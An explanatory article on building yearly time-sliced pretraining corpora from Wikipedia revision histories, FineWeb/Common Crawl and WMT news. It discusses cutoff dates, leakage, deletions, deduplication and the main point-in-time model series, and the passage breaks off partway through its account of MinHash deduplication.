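# Building time-sliced pretraining corpora from yearly web and Wikipedia snapshots to test how language models track change over time

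## What a time-sliced corpus is and what it is for

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers *pretrain* it by adjusting a neural network until it predicts a large body of writing, called the corpus, well. Nearly all the finished model's information about the world comes from the corpus, so that information stops at the date of the newest text in it.

A time-sliced corpus is a set of pretraining datasets, one for each period (usually a year). Each dataset, or slice, holds only text that existed by the end of its period, and the builders keep the slices as alike as possible in every other respect. Researchers train the same small model on each slice, producing a series of models that differ mainly in when their knowledge stops. The last date from which a slice may contain text is its *cutoff date*, which is also the cutoff date of the model trained on it. A model trained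 only on text available by its cutoff date is a *point-in-time model*. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by publication date, so nothing published after the cutoff goes into training.

In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained an early series of twelve models, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, on news articles and on Wikipedia as it stood on December 31st of that year. The 2018 model was trained on text from before the pandemic, so it cannot interpret the word "COVID-19", which the 2020 model handles easily.

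### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A program called a tokenizer first splits text into *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the developers compare these probabilities with the token that did come next, and slightly change the model's *parameters* (its adjustable numbers) to make that token more probable. They do this over billions of tokens.

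The penalty for each prediction is the *loss*: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Over a text of T tokens the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and *perplexity* is its exponential, exp(L). If a model gives the three correct tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, the average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4: the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

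Perplexity suits this work because it can be computed on any dated text, without exam questions or a grader. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than ten years of web text month by month, computes it on pages held out from training. One of its Wikipedia tests measures perplexity only on proper nouns, since changed facts tend to show up in names.

Larger models need more training text, and a widely used rule of thumb from 2022 is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, Drinkall's models, which have 117 million parameters, need 2.34 billion tokens, and each was trained on 2.5 billion. A builder has to find that much text from before the cutoff, and the same amount for each of the other years. Reliably dated text is scarce, which largely explains why the early yearly models are so small.

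### Text that comes with a date

Wikipedia has the best records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, regularly publishes *dumps*, large files that contain the articles and their revision history. Each revision has a time stamp, so a corpus builder can recover an article as it appeared on a given day.

News archives are the other obvious source, because a news article normally has a publication date. Drinkall and colleagues took their news text from the WMT News dataset, which researchers mostly use for machine translation. It covers 2007 to 2022 and is sorted by year, though not by month or day.

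Both are small next to Common Crawl. The Common Crawl Foundation has regularly scanned the public web since 2008 and published each scan openly, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). A scan typically takes about two weeks. The archive now holds 194.9 billion page captures, of which 112.7 billion (58%) yield at least 500 characters of clean text. Most of the larger yearly series are built from a filtered version of this archive, such as FineWeb or its subset of educational pages, FineWeb-Edu.

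Each page in Common Crawl carries a *crawl date*, the day the crawler downloaded it. A page downloaded in 2015 may have gone up in the 1990s. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *DATEDGPT* but argue that sorting by crawl date still achieves the main aim, because nothing crawled after the cutoff gets in. The crawl date is the latest date on which a text can have been written, so a 2015 slice contains no later writing. However, it is a sample of everything that was online in 2015, including old pages, rather than of what people wrote that year.

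### Why an ordinary corpus will not do

Developers of large models normally pool many years of web crawls and train on all of them together. This is sensible for building a capable model but unsuitable for studying change over time, because the model learns from 2013 and 2023 at once and the later year cannot be cleanly removed. Most documents in such a pool also lack a reliable date, so a builder cannot sort them by year. Drinkall and colleagues cite the missing dates as the main obstacle they faced in choosing their sources.

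Comparing finished models from different years does not solve the problem either. GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 3.2 (2024) also differ in size, design, and the amount and kind of training text, so the effect of the five years can't be separated from the effects of the other differences. The cutoff that a developer announces may also be inaccurate. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reported and effective cutoffs of modern models often disagree.

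*Leakage* is any text or information from after the cutoff date that reaches the model, by whatever route. A misdated page is a simple example. Gebhart and Funk (2026) discuss a subtler one, the tokenizer, in *SciTBERT*, their work on models for scientific papers and patents. A tokenizer built from text of all years may already have a compact token for a technical term that became common only after the cutoff, which gives the model a hint about the future before training begins. Gebhart and Funk therefore build a separate tokenizer for every cutoff year, but as a result, the numerical representations their models produce are not comparable from one year to the next.

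### Changing only the year

Time-sliced corpora allow a controlled experiment. Researchers keep the model design, training recipe, corpus size and *domain mix* (the share of the corpus that comes from each kind of source, such as news or Wikipedia) the same for every slice and change only the cutoff. Any difference between the 2014 and 2019 models is then, ideally, an effect of the five years between them.

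Each of these controls rules out a rival explanation. If the 2019 slice were twice as large, the 2019 model would probably be better at almost everything, and a reader might mistake its general quality for up-to-date knowledge. If the later slice had more news in it, the later model would do better on news for reasons that have little to do with the date. Drinkall and colleagues fix the mix at 60% news and 40% Wikipedia in every year. They draw the news from a *rolling window*, a span of fixed length (five years in their case) that moves forward with each slice, so that later slices do not accumulate old articles.

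*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) suggests that a lot goes wrong without such controls. It follows three large web corpora from 2013 on, and in all three the typical document gets longer over the years and the text becomes easier to compress. Around 2017 the number of distinct websites doubles in one corpus and triples in the other two. This happened because Common Crawl had started adding pages within two links of the million most popular domains, not because the web itself had tripled. Two models trained on raw web text from 2016 and 2018 would differ partly because of that decision, and careful training would not reveal this.

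Other kinds of drift are harder to classify. In the two of those corpora that run past 2022, the estimated share of machine-written text stays flat until ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, then climbs steeply. Filtering this text out would keep the slices more alike, but it would also remove a real change in the web, which is part of what is being studied. Leaving it in means that later models learn partly from the output of other models. Neither choice is neutral, so a builder has to decide which changes to study and which to treat as noise.

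Even with perfect controls, slices from different periods would still differ in what Drinkall and colleagues describe as new information and the style of each period. A model from 2012 may do poorly on a 2020 article because it lacks the facts or because vocabulary has changed, and the basic comparison does not separate the two.

### What researchers do with the models

Researchers use time-sliced corpora to study two questions about change. One is *temporal generalisation*, meaning how well a model trained on text from one period handles text from another, especially a later one. Studies usually test models with different training cutoffs on text from each of several years. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues reported the best-known result in 2021, and Kocur summarises it in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Models get worse on text from beyond their training period, and making them bigger does not by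 itself fix this.

Raw losses in such a grid are hard to compare across test years because text from some years is easier to predict. If the web becomes more compressible, and therefore more predictable, every model may have a lower loss on recent pages. Researchers can correct for this with *excess loss*, which is a model's loss on a test year minus the loss of a model trained on that year. For example, if a 2015 model had a loss of 3.2 on text from 2020 and a 2020 model had a loss of 3.0, the excess loss would be 0.2, meaning that the older model's perplexity would be about 22% higher. This comparison is fair only if the two models are equally good apart from their dates, so it depends on the same controls as the other comparisons.

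The other, narrower question is how knowledge becomes outdated, which average loss can miss altogether. Most of the tokens in an article about a country are ordinary words that any model predicts well, and only a handful give the name of the president. An outdated model can therefore do nearly as well as a current one on the whole article while getting the one changed fact wrong. This is why Li and colleagues separate changed from unchanged facts when they compare successive versions of Wikipedia. Their broader interest is in how to keep a model current without retraining it from scratch. A model that trains only on new text forgets some of what it learned from older text, and the standard remedy is *replay*, mixing older text in with the new during training.

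A third use has grown faster than the other two, mostly in finance. Economists want to know whether a language model can forecast, say, share prices from news headlines. The natural test is a *backtest*, in which the model makes predictions about past dates and the researcher compares them with what happened. Yan and colleagues ask whether a model that correctly predicts the crash of 2008 worked it out from the news of the time or had seen the outcome in its training text. With an ordinary model, researchers can't tell. Even a faint hint can affect the forecast, as in Drinkall and colleagues' example of a model that associates "Enron" with "bankrupt" and so rates the company's shares poorly long before anyone had reason to. Economists call this influence of later knowledge lookahead bias.

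*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) expresses the problem as a formula, in which the loss measured in a backtest equals the true loss on unseen data minus a leakage term. When the leakage term is positive, the measured loss is too low and the model looks better than it is. The term disappears if a text's chance of being in the training set does not depend on whether it is also in the test set. A strict cutoff meets that condition by excluding every text dated after the cutoff from the training set, provided that the dates are right.

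Other methods attempt the same thing with less compute. Some economists mask company names in headlines so that the model cannot recognise the companies. Others start from a *temporally adapted model*, which is trained first on text from all periods and then on text from one period, in the hope that the extra training will make it reflect only what was known at that time. Drinkall and colleagues built models of this kind for comparison, and the later knowledge remained. Training separately on each slice takes far more compute, but it does not depend on removing knowledge a model has already learned.

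### The main series

The table lists the main series, including ChronoGPT, the model family on which He and colleagues built their instruction-following version. Parameters and tokens are in millions (M), billions (B) and trillions (T).

| Series | Cutoffs | Parameters | Training tokens | Source of text | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | yearly, 2011–2022 | 117M | 2.5B per model | Wikipedia revisions, WMT news | Drinkall and colleagues |
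| ChronoGPT | yearly, 1999–2024 | about 1.55B | about 70B | dated web snapshots, archived news, scientific literature | He and colleagues |
| DatedGPT | yearly, 2013–2024 | 1.3B | about 100B per model | FineWeb-Edu | Yan and colleagues |
| PIT | yearly, 2013–2024 | 1.5B and 4B | 170B and 1T by the end of the run | FineWeb | Kelly and colleagues |
| SciTBERT | yearly, 2013–2025 | 149M | separate budget for each year | scientific papers, patents, FineWeb-Edu | Gebhart and Funk |
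| TiC-LM | 114 monthly steps, May 2013 to July 2024 | 1B and 3B | 220B or 440B over the whole run | Common Crawl | Li and colleagues |

The token column doesn't show whether each year's model was trained on the same amount of text. Time Machine GPT and DatedGPT give every year's model about the same amount. PIT is a single run over text in date order, from which Kelly and colleagues saved a copy at the end of each year, so the 2014 copy has had much less training than the 2024 one. ChronoGPT grows in the same way. Its model card, manelalab's *chrono gpt v1 20221231*, lists 21 billion tokens of text from before 2000 for the first model and a further 65 billion in yearly updates up to 2024. That total of 86 billion is more than the 70 billion that He and colleagues mention. In series like these, a difference between an early and a late model reflects both the passing of time and the amount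 of training.

SciTBERT's models are encoders, which turn a document into a list of numbers for search and classification and do not write text. They learn by filling in hidden tokens, so next-token perplexity does not apply to them as it does to the other models.

None of these models comes close to the leading commercial systems, and Yan and colleagues say they are not trying to replace those systems. A small model is enough for a backtest if its training data contains nothing later than its stated cutoff date, because its score then gives a conservative lower bound on how much of the forecasting success remains without knowledge of the outcome.

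Related models use much older text, taken from digitised print. They include the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM of Luo and colleagues, limited to text up to 1913, and the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930, limited to text from before 1931.

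## Rebuilding Wikipedia as it stood at the end of each year

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, stores the full text of a page with every edit, so a single dump with the complete revision history is enough to rebuild the encyclopedia as it stood at the end of any earlier year.

### From one dump to a series of slices

Most people who download Wikipedia take only the current articles. According to Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ*, the current version of every page in English Wikipedia, including talk and user pages, was 128 GB uncompressed in May 2016, while the full history was 14.4 TB. The full-history dump stores the whole article again for every revision, and the article on George W. Bush had 46,013 revisions by that summer.

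For years, Wikipedia's revision history came in files with "pages-meta-history" in their names. The Wikimedia Foundation decided in January 2026 to deprecate these files, according to the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Wikimedia now asks people to use its new "MediaWiki Content File Exports" instead, so anyone following older instructions has to change the first step.

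The builder then picks one revision of each page for each year. If $R_p$ is the set of revisions of page $p$, $t_r$ is the time of revision $r$, and $c$ is the cutoff, the choice is

$$r^*(p,c) = \arg\max_{r \in R_p,\ t_r \le c} t_r$$

which is the latest revision on or before the cutoff. Suppose someone created a page on 3 March 2012, and others edited it on 20 November 2013 and 5 January 2014 and then left it alone. The 2011 slice doesn't contain the page. The 2012 slice gets the March text, the 2013 slice gets the November text, and every slice from 2014 on gets the January text. Since the rule repeats the last text for as long as nobody edits the page, neighbouring slices share a great deal of their content word for word.

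Drinkall and colleagues chose the revisions before extracting any text, so they didn't have to clean thousands of versions that no slice would use. A builder can make the whole selection from Wikimedia's "stub" files, which contain the page titles, revision numbers and time stamps but no text. Another option is `wikiq`, a program in Community Data Science Collective's *mediawiki_dump_tools* (2026) that turns a history dump into a table with one row per revision.

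Titles need separate treatment because a dump lists a page's entire history under its latest title. Swaziland became Eswatini in 2018, so a builder who takes the 2015 revision of that article from a recent dump gets a 2015 text under a 2018 name, which is a small amount of leakage. Drinkall and colleagues report that their reconstruction accounted for title changes. A builder can get the old titles from Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets*, which include a monthly table of page events since 2001 with renames already traced.

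Redirects, which are pages that only send readers to another page, cause a similar error. Builders normally drop them, but a page that is a redirect today may have been a full article in 2012, and a filter based on its current status would delete that article. `wikiq` avoids this by reading the redirect status from the text of each revision.

The last big step is to convert wikitext, the markup language Wikipedia's editors write in, to plain text. Drinkall and colleagues used an open-source program, wiki-dump-reader, to strip out file links, emphasis marks, comments, indents, HTML and references. They then stored one partition per year and published the partitions alongside the models.

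### Templates and infoboxes

Cleaning can remove facts along with the markup. Templates are pieces of wikitext or layout that editors define once and call from many articles. They produce the infoboxes that list such things as a country's population and head of government. MediaWiki inserts a template's output when a reader opens the article, but the official history dumps contain only the call. A cleaner that deletes the call also deletes any values editors typed into it. Drinkall and colleagues end their list of removed features with "etc." and don't mention templates, so it is unclear whether any infobox text survives in their slices. If it doesn't, the slices have lost some of the facts that change most visibly from year to year.

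Rendering the old revisions as web pages would bring the infoboxes back, but it could also add text from later years. MediaWiki uses the newest version of each template, even for an old revision. If a template holds a list of current ministers, a 2012 article rendered today will show today's ministers.

Mitrevski, Piccardi and West (2020), in *WikiHist.html*, converted English Wikipedia's revision history up to 1 March 2019 from wikitext to HTML. They ran their own copies of MediaWiki with an added component that intercepts each template call and supplies the latest version of the template that predates the article revision. This produced 580 million revisions of 5.8 million articles, about 7 TB compressed. In their comparison, more than half of the links between articles appeared only after rendering. The method fails for templates that editors have since deleted, because their history is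 deleted too, and raw markup stays in the text.

Mitrevski and colleagues thought wikitext was acceptable for training language models because, in their view, these models need only a large representative corpus. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model but less convincing for a time-sliced corpus, which is meant to record which facts held in which year. Their dataset contains everything needed for rendered slices up to the end of 2018, and later years would need a new run.

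### Old dumps and crawled copies

Downloading a dump made at the time looks simpler than rebuilding one. An old dump also has the page titles then in use and the pages that editors later deleted.

It is hard to find a dump for every year. The Wikimedia Foundation deletes its dumps after about six months, according to the note on *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, a set of files that researchers archived for that reason. Older dumps survive only where somebody saved them, and for a few years Wikimedia did not manage regular runs for English. The dumps that survive may also not date from the end of a year. The *Wikipedia 2008 & 2010 Dataset* takes its 2008 articles from a dump of 3 January 2008, three days too late for a strict 2007 slice. *PIT ≤2022*, a 10-billion-token corpus with a cutoff of 31 December 2022 (unrelated to the PIT models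 of Kelly and colleagues), uses a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2022, which includes nothing from after the cutoff but misses the nine months before it.

A dump can also contain outdated versions of pages. A bug report in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Data quality* describes an HTML dump of German Wikipedia from 1 February 2024 that contained a 2021 revision of the page "Jibril", although an editor had turned the page into a redirect in 2023.

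Web crawls also contain copies of Wikipedia, and series built only from FineWeb get their Wikipedia text from these copies. A crawler misses some articles and downloads the others on different days, so a year's crawls show different articles at different dates. Other websites also republish Wikipedia text, often without updating it, so a page crawled in 2015 may reproduce an article from 2009. Crawled copies do have the infoboxes as readers saw them, but the history dump can provide the complete encyclopedia on a fixed date, and the builder can clean every year's text with the same program.

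### How large the slices are

Drinkall and colleagues rebuilt Wikipedia as it stood at the end of each year from 2004 to 2023 and give token counts for 2007 to 2022. The table shows a selection of these counts. The last column covers a core of important articles that goes into every training set.

| End of year | Whole Wikipedia slice (billion tokens) | Core articles (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
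| 2007 | 2.68 | 11.9 |
| 2009 | 4.58 | 27.4 |
| 2011 | 6.15 | 78.3 |
| 2013 | 7.11 | 86.8 |
| 2015 | 8.41 | 95.6 |
| 2017 | 9.45 | 103.3 |
| 2019 | 9.87 | 71.3 |
| 2021 | 10.21 | 74.0 |
| 2022 | 8.54 | 73.4 |

The slices grow by almost 0.9 billion tokens a year between 2007 and 2011 and by only about 0.2 billion a year between 2017 and 2021. The 2022 slice is 16% smaller than the 2021 slice, a drop that Drinkall and colleagues do not explain. English Wikipedia kept gaining articles that year, so it is very unlikely to have shrunk by a sixth. Later deletions can't explain the drop either, because they remove more from old slices than from recent ones. The most likely cause seems to be a fault or change in the processing. The drop probably had little effect on the models, since each uses only about a billion tokens of Wikipedia (40% of its training text), but the published partitions would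 mislead anyone who used them to measure Wikipedia's growth.

A second puzzle is that Drinkall and colleagues report 10.21 billion tokens for December 2021, more than twice the 4.7 billion that Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) counted in 6.3 million English articles from the same month for *TemporalWiki*, a benchmark for keeping language models up to date. A similar gap appears in the early years. The articles in the January 2008 dump mentioned above take up 5.7 GB, or about 1.4 billion tokens at a rough four characters per token, while the 2007 slice has 2.68 billion.

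One possible reason is that the slices contain more than articles. Drinkall and colleagues refer to "approximately 60 million articles on Wikipedia", ten times the number in English. That figure roughly matches the number of articles in all language editions. It also matches the number of English pages of every kind, which Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, puts at 62 million. If the slices do include talk pages and user pages, each model's Wikipedia training data includes editors' discussions of articles. Lighter cleaning could also explain some of the difference. It would be worth checking a sample before reusing the partitions.

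### Old revisions, vandalism and deleted pages

The selection rule excludes text written after the cutoff but sets no limit on how old a text can be. Drinkall and colleagues plotted the revision dates in their 2020 training set and found some from before 2006. They justify keeping these revisions by arguing that they were the existing versions of the pages at the cutoff, and that the content was evidently considered current enough not to need a newer revision.

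The first half of this defence is sound, because a snapshot should contain what readers saw, and a reader who opened the page on 31 December 2020 would have seen that text. The second half is too generous. Many pages go unedited because nobody maintains them, and an article on a small town may still give the 2001 census as the latest. A recent date doesn't prove that anyone checked the facts either, because correcting a comma gives the whole page a new time stamp. So the 2020 slice contains some statements that were already false in 2020, and a model may repeat an outdated fact it learned from an accurate snapshot. Anyone who uses the yearly models to study outdated knowledge has to allow for this.

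Vandalism can cause the opposite problem, where the selected revision is too recent. If someone defaces an article late on 31 December and an editor repairs it the next morning, the rule selects the defaced version. Drinkall and colleagues acknowledge that the selected revisions may contain inaccuracies, and they did no extra checks. They cite a 2014 study that found Wikipedia's drug information 99.7% accurate, but add that articles on other subjects may be less accurate.

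A builder can easily improve the snapshot by skipping revisions that other editors later reverted, which Wikimedia's table of page events marks and `wikiq` also detects. But a revert made in January is information from after the cutoff, even if it only helps to choose between texts that already existed. A stricter builder could use only reverts made before the cutoff and require that the chosen revision had already stood for a few days.

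Deleted pages are harder to deal with. Mitrevski and colleagues state that a history dump covers only the pages that still exist on the day Wikimedia makes it, so when administrators delete a page, its whole history disappears from later dumps. In its FAQ, Wikimedia also gives deleted pages as one reason for not publishing the raw text tables, which may still contain pages that it "cannot reproduce".

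While building the new exports, engineers found that their system had failed to process deletions, as recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Spike* (2024). When one of them checked ten days of English revisions, the new system still held 19,347 that the live database had dropped along with their pages. At the 120 edits a minute that Jang and colleagues cite for English Wikipedia, ten days bring about 1.7 million edits, so roughly 1% had been deleted by the time of the check. Many were presumably on new pages that administrators removed within days, and few of those would have been in a year-end slice anyway. The check doesn't measure how many long-standing articles are deleted over ten years.

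The loss matters more than its size suggests because it is systematic. Editors delete hoaxes and articles on subjects they have come to regard as unimportant. An article about a promising company may have existed in 2013 but been deleted by 2017, after the company failed. A 2013 slice made from a 2023 dump lacks that article, and so over-represents companies that people still cared about later. Every sentence in the slice existed in 2013, but later decisions affected which articles it includes. The effect is negligible for a study of vocabulary, but in a backtest on company news it is a weak version of the bias that the cutoff should prevent. Old dumps, where they survive, are the only practical way to recover the missing pages.

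### A core of 10,000 articles

Each Time Machine GPT model was trained on only a small part of the Wikipedia slice for its year. Apart from the core, Drinkall and colleagues drew articles at random until they had enough tokens. By their figures, an ordinary article had about a 9% chance of selection in 2020 and again in 2021. If the draws were independent, fewer than 1% of these articles went into both training sets. A difference between the two models on a minor subject may therefore be due to which training set included an article on it.

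The core removes this element of chance for the most important subjects. Wikipedia's *Vital articles* page describes nested lists of the subjects that editors think most deserve excellent articles, with 10 subjects at Level 1, 100 at Level 2, 1,000 at Level 3, 10,000 at Level 4 and more at Level 5. Drinkall and colleagues put all the Level 4 articles into every training set. Each model therefore trains on articles about the same 10,000 subjects, as they stood at the end of its year, so an experimenter can ask the 2014 and 2019 models about any of these subjects knowing that both were trained on the article.

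They used the list as it stood at the end of each year, so its membership changes slightly from year to year. A single modern list would have kept the subjects identical, but it would also have let later opinion affect the early slices, for example by including a politician whom hardly anyone had heard of in 2011.

The common core of 10,000 articles had 78 million tokens in 2011 and 73 million in 2022, about 3% of each model's training text. It grew to 103 million tokens in 2017, then fell by about a quarter to 76 million the next year, which Drinkall and colleagues don't comment on. Articles on major subjects rarely shrink that much together, so some of the listed articles may not have been matched in the dump. This can easily happen if the list has a page under its old title and the dump has it under the new one. The models probably do share most of the 10,000 articles, but a careful user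 would check the ones an experiment depends on.

### Training only on the differences

Jang and colleagues wanted to update an existing model month by month, so they built their training sets differently. Most of Wikipedia stays the same from one month to the next, so training on all of it for every update wastes most of the computation. They also doubted that whole snapshots were the best way to teach the model new facts. So they compared successive monthly snapshots from August to December 2021 and kept only what was new.

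Their algorithm checks each article in the newer snapshot for one with the same page number in the older snapshot. Page numbers stay the same when a title changes, so renamed articles still match. If there is no match, the article is new and goes into the training set whole. If there is a match, the algorithm compares the two versions paragraph by paragraph. A paragraph that shares no sentence with the old article goes in whole. If only some of its sentences match, only the sentences that differ go in, and unchanged paragraphs are left out. The set for November to December includes the new article on the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and a sentence from the article on a Philippine lender whose branch count had risen from 520 to 536.

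The set of differences between August and September has 347 million tokens, drawn from about 306,000 of the 6.3 million articles, while the full snapshot has 4.6 billion tokens. The sets for the other months were similar in size, and the largest had 376 million tokens. On eight GPUs, an update took about 2.5 hours with the differences and about 24 hours with the full snapshot.

The four sets contain 1.4 billion tokens in total, but the encyclopedia grew by only about 0.1 billion over those months, so most of the new text replaced or reworded older text. Jang and colleagues warn that an edit need not reflect any change in the world. An editor may rephrase a sentence or add a fact that had been true for a century. Each set of differences shows what editors worked on that month, which overlaps only partly with what happened.

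Sets like these cannot replace yearly slices for models trained from scratch. A model trained only on the differences for 2021 would miss the pages that nobody edited that year, which include much of an encyclopedia's core content. Jang and colleagues could leave out the unchanged text because their starting model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, had already trained on the complete August snapshot. They test their updated models separately on changed and unchanged facts.

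Their method also doesn't record deletions. The algorithm takes text only from the newer snapshot, so when editors remove a false statement, nothing enters the training set, and a model that learned the statement in August gets no signal in September that it was removed. Jang and colleagues leave this to future work. Full yearly slices avoid this problem if each model is trained from scratch, because the removed statement is absent from the next model's training data.

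## Dating news and web text and keeping later text out

Wikipedia records when an editor saved each version of an article. Most other text has no such record, so anyone sorting it by year has to find a date for each document and work out what that date refers to.

### Written, published and crawled

Three dates matter for a web page: the day someone wrote the text, the day a site published it, and the day a crawler downloaded the archived copy. They nearly always fall in that order, but the gaps between them range from minutes to decades. For example, a museum may put a speech written in 1963 online in 1998, and Common Crawl may download the page in 2015.

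Filtering by crawl date keeps out text written later, but it doesn't limit how old a page can be. So in Yan and colleagues' example, a page from the 1990s counts as 2015 text.

Publication dates would sort the pages more sensibly than crawl dates, but they are more likely to let later text in, because publishers change pages after posting them. Suppose a newspaper posts an article about a company in November 2015 and in 2018 adds a paragraph about its bankruptcy, and an archive collects the page in 2021. The publication date is still 2015, so filtering by it puts the bankruptcy paragraph in the 2015 slice. Filtering by crawl date would keep the whole page out of that slice.

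A builder who relies on publication dates also needs to know when each page last changed, or to have a copy captured soon after publication. For *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022), a collection of Voice of America journalism in 44 languages, researchers tried to record both a publication date and a modification date for each page they scraped. With both dates, a builder can drop any article that changed after the cutoff.

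The recorded publication date may also be wrong. He et al., who rely on such dates for ChronoGPT's training text, give the example of an old newspaper or journal scanned with the wrong time stamp. Such errors can put later text in an early slice.

In SciTBERT, Gebhart and Funk date each document by the latest time at which anyone could have produced it. They take this to be the publication year in the Semantic Scholar database for scientific papers, the year of the Common Crawl snapshot for web pages, and the application year for US patents.

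The patent rule is unusual in using the date of writing rather than the date of publication. The US patent office normally publishes an application about 18 months after the inventor files it, so SciTBERT's 2015 model trained on applications that outsiders could not read until 2016 or 2017. Gebhart and Funk acknowledge this, describing each model as one that a researcher could have trained at the end of the year with immediate access to the sources. This works for studying how inventors described their work in 2015, but in a test of whether an outside observer could have predicted which technologies would succeed, it gives the model information the observer would not have had.

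### What FineWeb's dates record

Kelly and colleagues, who trained the PIT models on the web corpus FineWeb, say that its time stamps are publication time stamps. Yan and colleagues, who used FineWeb's educational subset, call them crawl time stamps. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) also call them crawl time stamps in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, which uses the PIT models to study how knowledge builds up during training. They add that each year's snapshot also contains older pages that have stayed online.

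Kelly and colleagues are mistaken. The *FineWeb Datasheet*, from Hugging Face, the company that released the corpus, defines the "date" field as the crawl date supplied by Common Crawl. Its sample record is a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée from a British cooking site, dated 15 October 2021 at 21:20:12, when the crawler fetched the page. The record has no field for the day the site posted the recipe.

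The cutoff holds despite this mistake. A page that the crawler downloaded by December 2015 was online by then, so the 2015 PIT model still meets Kelly and colleagues' own definition of a point-in-time model. But the mistake changes how to interpret the series. The PIT models train on text in the order Common Crawl collected it, though a reader of the paper would take this to be the order in which people published it. A new checkpoint has therefore trained on new writing from its year mixed with a great deal of older text.

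FineWeb removes near-duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that stays online can appear in every snapshot. In an experiment described in its datasheet, keeping only one document per web address across all snapshots removed 71.5% of the tokens. At least that share of the text therefore comes from addresses that the crawler visited more than once. The figure overstates the overlap between yearly slices, since some repeat visits fall within the same year and some pages, such as the front pages of news sites, have new content each time. Even so, neighbouring slices must have many pages in common, which makes the models trained on them more alike than they would be if each slice held only text written that year.

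FineWeb also determines when many of the series start. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 snapshots. According to Hugging Face's longer account, *FineWeb*, Common Crawl had released all 96 since 2013, and the only earlier ones are three crawls from 2008 to 2012 in an older file format. This is why DatedGPT, PIT and SciTBERT all begin in 2013.

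Anyone who sorts the educational subset by year should check that the date field is present, because some parts originally lacked it. In *Add "date" column to "default" subset*, lhoestq pointed out the gap and proposed a fix, which Hugging Face accepted. The snapshot name, such as CC-MAIN-2021-43, also contains the year, which is all that Gebhart and Funk's rule requires.

### The WMT news archive

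Drinkall and colleagues needed a news archive that went back further than FineWeb. The organisers of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, have collected news from the web since 2007 and release it to competitors as training data. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) describes the standard version as one file per year of shuffled sentences without duplicates. That version is of little use for training a language model because no passage is longer than a sentence. But WMT's *translation task* (2019) also lists versions of the English and German archives that keep each document whole, and Drinkall and colleagues used the English one.

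The table gives a selection of their token counts after they removed repeated articles.

| Year | News from that year (million tokens) | All news since 2007 (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 115 | 115 |
| 2009 | 505 | 1,033 |
| 2010 | 233 | 1,267 |
| 2011 | 505 | 1,772 |
| 2013 | 727 | 2,926 |
| 2015 | 725 | 4,376 |
| 2017 | 929 | 5,864 |
| 2018 | 559 | 6,423 |
| 2020 | 1,050 | 8,272 |
| 2022 | 1,068 | 10,357 |

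Each Time Machine GPT model needs 1.5 billion tokens of news, which is 60% of its training text. The archive did not yet hold that much at the end of 2010, so 2011 was the earliest possible cutoff, and the 2011 model had to use about 85% of the news available by then. The archive's size depends on how much news was collected as well as how much was published. It holds 40% less news from 2018 than from 2017, although newspapers did not cut their output by that much.

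The archive is dated only by year, so a mid-year cutoff is impossible. It is also unclear how Drinkall and colleagues applied their sampling formula, which favours recent articles and measures an article's age in days.

Some news archives have finer dates. Every story in English Gigaword, a newswire collection distributed by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), has an identifier containing the year, month and day, according to LDC's *README File for the ENGLISH GIGAWORD TEXT CORPUS*. Common Crawl's *News Dataset Available* (2016) announced a separate crawl of news sites, with new files every day sorted by year and month. This crawl would allow monthly slices, but it starts too late for a series that begins in 2011.

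A builder should also read some of the text before trusting it. In the study of news writing, English passed the researchers' manual checks, but they dropped Hungarian because leftover markup and computer code in the files looked like growth in the use of certain words. Such faults are especially harmful in a time-sliced corpus, where a change in the collection software can look like a change in the language.

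### Exact and approximate duplicates

Drinkall and colleagues removed repeated articles with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Identical articles always get the same fingerprint, and two different articles are extremely unlikely to share one. The program can therefore compare fingerprints instead of full texts and delete any article whose fingerprint has already appeared.

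SHA-256 deduplication finds only exact copies, because changing a single comma produces an unrelated fingerprint. News contains many near-copies. A press agency sends a story to dozens of newspapers, and each writes its own headline or cuts the last paragraph. A site may also publish the same report several times in a day with small updates. These versions all count as different articles, so the training set gives extra weight to agency stories.

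Drinkall and colleagues do not specify whether they looked for repeats within each year's file or across the whole archive. If they searched the whole archive, it would matter which copy they kept. For example, if a newspaper reprinted a 2014 article in 2016 and the program kept only the 2016 copy, the 2014 slice would lose an article because of a later reprint.

FineWeb's builders use a method called MinHash, which also catches approximate copies. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and applies 112 different hash functions to every run. For each function it keeps only the smallest value. If $s$ is the share of runs that two documents have in common (out of all the runs that occur in either), the chance that their smallest values agree for any one function is also $s$. The program sorts the 112 values into 14 groups of eight and treats the documents as duplicates if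 all eight values agree in at least one group. The chance of this is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

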